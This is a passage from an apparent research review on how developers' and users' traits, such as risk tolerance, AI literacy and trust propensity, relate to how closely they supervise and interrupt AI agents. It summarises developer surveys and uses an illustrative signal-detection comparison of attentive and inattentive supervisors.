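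Students who described themselves as risk-takers less often relied on the alarm's silence without checking, perhaps because checking meant neglecting the circle and so was the risky choice. Three aspects of decision-making style also predicted this unchecked reliance, but none of the characteristics predicted whether students obeyed the alarm when it sounded. Even the positive results may be due to chance. Hidalgo and colleagues report four, but testing all 28 characteristics against their five kinds of behavior would take 140 tests, of which about seven would reach the usual 5% threshold if no characteristic mattered.

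Attitude seems more closely related to how much people watch the automation. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This average combines only three correlations from two experiments, with 35 and 6 participants. In the larger experiment, the correlation for general trust was −0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.09, so the effect is plausible but not established.

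### Why some developers grant more autonomy

Surveys of developers show much larger differences between people, though they don't measure trust in machines. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Of these developers, 53% chose 4 or 5 for testing, and 34% did for planning. For every activity, the ratings ranged from 1 to 5.

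Wu and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation came from the developer and how much from the activity. They modeled each rating as the sum of the overall average, an amount for the developer, an amount for the activity, and a remainder. Suppose the average is 3.2, a generally permissive developer adds 0.8, and planning subtracts 0.3. The model then predicts a rating of 3.7. If she gives a 2 because her agent once planned a database migration that went badly wrong, the remainder is −1.7.

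Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in how much autonomy they allow, differences between activities for 2.1%, and the remainder for 70.3%. The developer therefore explained about 13 times as much of the variance as the activity. But individual developers were not very consistent across activities. These figures imply a correlation of only about 0.28 between developers' ratings for two different activities, so their ratings for testing would explain about 8% of the variation in their ratings for planning.

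The large remainder includes measurement error and people's particular reasons for trusting an agent with one job and not another. In *Assistant or Actor?*, the students' trust in a single agent varied significantly across five tasks. Email drafting was the only task where their wish to approve the agent's actions clearly exceeded their trust in it, apparently because a sent email can't be taken back.

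The 27.6% includes every difference that follows a developer from one activity to the next, such as her employer's rules, the value of her project, her skill, the agent she uses and how she interprets a "4", so it doesn't show that an attitude is the cause. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which would make one person's answers similar across activities whatever her attitude. Developers who defer to an agent because they can't judge its work can also appear to trust it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, although both could make the same mistake.

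Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, measured some personal traits. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. Language models sorted the written answers into five levels of autonomy, and their classifications closely matched those of human coders on a sample. In 74% of answers, the most autonomy the developer would accept still required approval before the AI's work took effect. In the other 26%, the AI could go ahead without approval, subject at most to an optional human veto.

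Developers who were more tolerant of risk accepted more autonomy, as did those with more experience of AI. An increase of one standard deviation in risk tolerance multiplied the odds of letting the AI proceed without approval by 1.46, which would raise a share of 26% to roughly 34%. Neither liking new technology for its own sake nor years of software experience made a detectable difference.

These traits explain little of the total variation, since all the measured predictors together, including the type of work, accounted for only 7%. Allowing each developer a separate baseline raised this to 49%, so developers seem to differ consistently in ways that risk tolerance, enthusiasm and experience don't capture. The 49% may be inflated, because Choudhuri and colleagues often split one person's written answer into ratings for several tasks. A developer who wrote one general sentence about AI could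 get the same rating several times.

The type of work also mattered more at Microsoft than among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed. At Microsoft, the odds of accepting more autonomy were about a third as high for work such as mentoring and communication as for writing code. Choudhuri and colleagues covered a wider range of work and asked what people would accept over the next few years rather than what they currently allowed. Neither survey recorded interruptions.

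### Developers who know the risks

Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents reported less scrutiny of agents' actions than other developers did, although worry about agents might be expected to lead to closer supervision. Wu and colleagues asked developers whether they were aware of any security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, such as generated code that contained passwords. Of the 147 who were, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns.

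Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey. The odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76. Applying the adjusted ratio to the 43% would give about 68% (95% confidence interval roughly 50% to 81%). Heavy use, as the survey measured it, explains little of the gap, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

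This association does not establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. Developers who approve actions without looking may cause more incidents and therefore know about more of them. Some may work at companies where agents do more and go wrong more often. People who tick many boxes in one survey question may also tick many in the next. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible.

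More worried developers were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their prompts, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Developers who reviewed code carefully also didn't seem to be much more careful about approving the agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking people how carefully they review code would therefore be a poor way to predict how carefully they answer an agent's requests.

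### AI literacy and need for cognition

AI literacy is an understanding of how AI systems work and fail. It differs from task expertise, since someone can know how language models produce false statements and still not notice that an agent has mishandled a refund. People with low AI literacy often have high trust in AI. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students who knew less about how language models work reported more trust in ChatGPT. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a participant who rated their own AI literacy at 1 out of 5 and responded to a chatbot's extravagant flattery by saying they would assume it was right. Other participants noticed odd behavior but doubted their own judgment and said nothing.

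Someone who reacts this way to an agent would see the warning sign but let the work continue. That suggests a higher criterion for interrupting, though these participants were responding to chatbots and had no running task to stop.

Literacy scores are a less promising predictor of behavior. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people were trained by playing the part of a language model. The training raised their literacy scores and made them harder for AI to persuade. But neither literacy nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded, so the training seems to have worked through something the scales didn't measure.

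*Need for cognition* is the extent to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high might be more likely than low scorers to check an agent's reasoning instead of accepting its summary. The nearest evidence comes from a study of warnings about AI health advice, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), in which explaining the risks reduced trust, especially among people with low AI literacy. People with high literacy became more confident about their decisions, while people with a low need for cognition became less confident. Such a warning could make an inexperienced supervisor more suspicious of an agent but no better at deciding when to stop it. The experiment measured trust and confidence, so it doesn't show whether that happens.

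### Whether trusting people interrupt less

Supervisors who trust automation might interrupt less because they look less often, or because they watch as closely as anyone but want stronger evidence before stepping in. The following invented supervisors have equally good judgment when they are watching, and 10% of the turns they supervise deviate.

| | Watches every turn, ready to stop | Watches every turn, reluctant to stop | Watches half of the turns, ready to stop |
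|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Sensitivity d' | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Criterion c | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Turns interrupted | 12.5% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Interruptions justified | 64% | 93% | 64% |

Both trusting supervisors miss 60% of the deviations. The reluctant one has the same sensitivity as the first supervisor, but the one who looks away has lower sensitivity because they can't judge turns they haven't seen. The common-sense guess that attitude affects only the criterion therefore holds only if trusting people watch as much as others do, and the correlations with monitoring give some reason to doubt that.

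The remedies also differ, because the reluctant supervisor needs to act on weaker evidence and the inattentive one needs to look more often. Researchers could tell them apart by reviewing a sample of their interruptions on similar tasks. Almost all of the reluctant supervisor's interruptions would be justified, but the inattentive supervisor's would be justified no more often than those of someone who watches everything.

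A trusting person might even interrupt more often than a wary one, because someone who turns on auto-approve has to interrupt the agent to block an action that a warier colleague could refuse when asked for approval. Risk-tolerant developers in the Microsoft survey were more willing to let the AI proceed without approval, so a fair comparison of interruption rates would give everyone the same permission settings.

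Among studies of language-model agents, *Plan-Then-Execute* comes closest to testing whether attitudes toward automation predict interruptions. However, it linked a general tendency to trust automation only to slightly worse judgments of the agent's final results, and it doesn't show whether more trusting participants stepped in less.

### Whether the effect fades with experience

General attitudes toward automation should matter most at first, when people know little about a particular agent, but their influence may fade slowly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people worked with an automated system through 40 trials. Those with a greater general propensity to trust still reported more trust at the end, even after accounting for how reliable each person's system had been. The published statistics imply that final reported trust was more strongly correlated with reliability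 (about 0.50) than with propensity to trust (about 0.31).

People may change how much they depend on automation before they change how much they say they trust it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colors. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% during the experiment for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The groups never differed in how much they said they trusted the aid, but each adjusted how much it depended on the aid as the accuracy changed. If people treat agents the same way, a supervisor who still says they distrust machines after a few months with a reliable agent may interrupt it no more often than other supervisors do.
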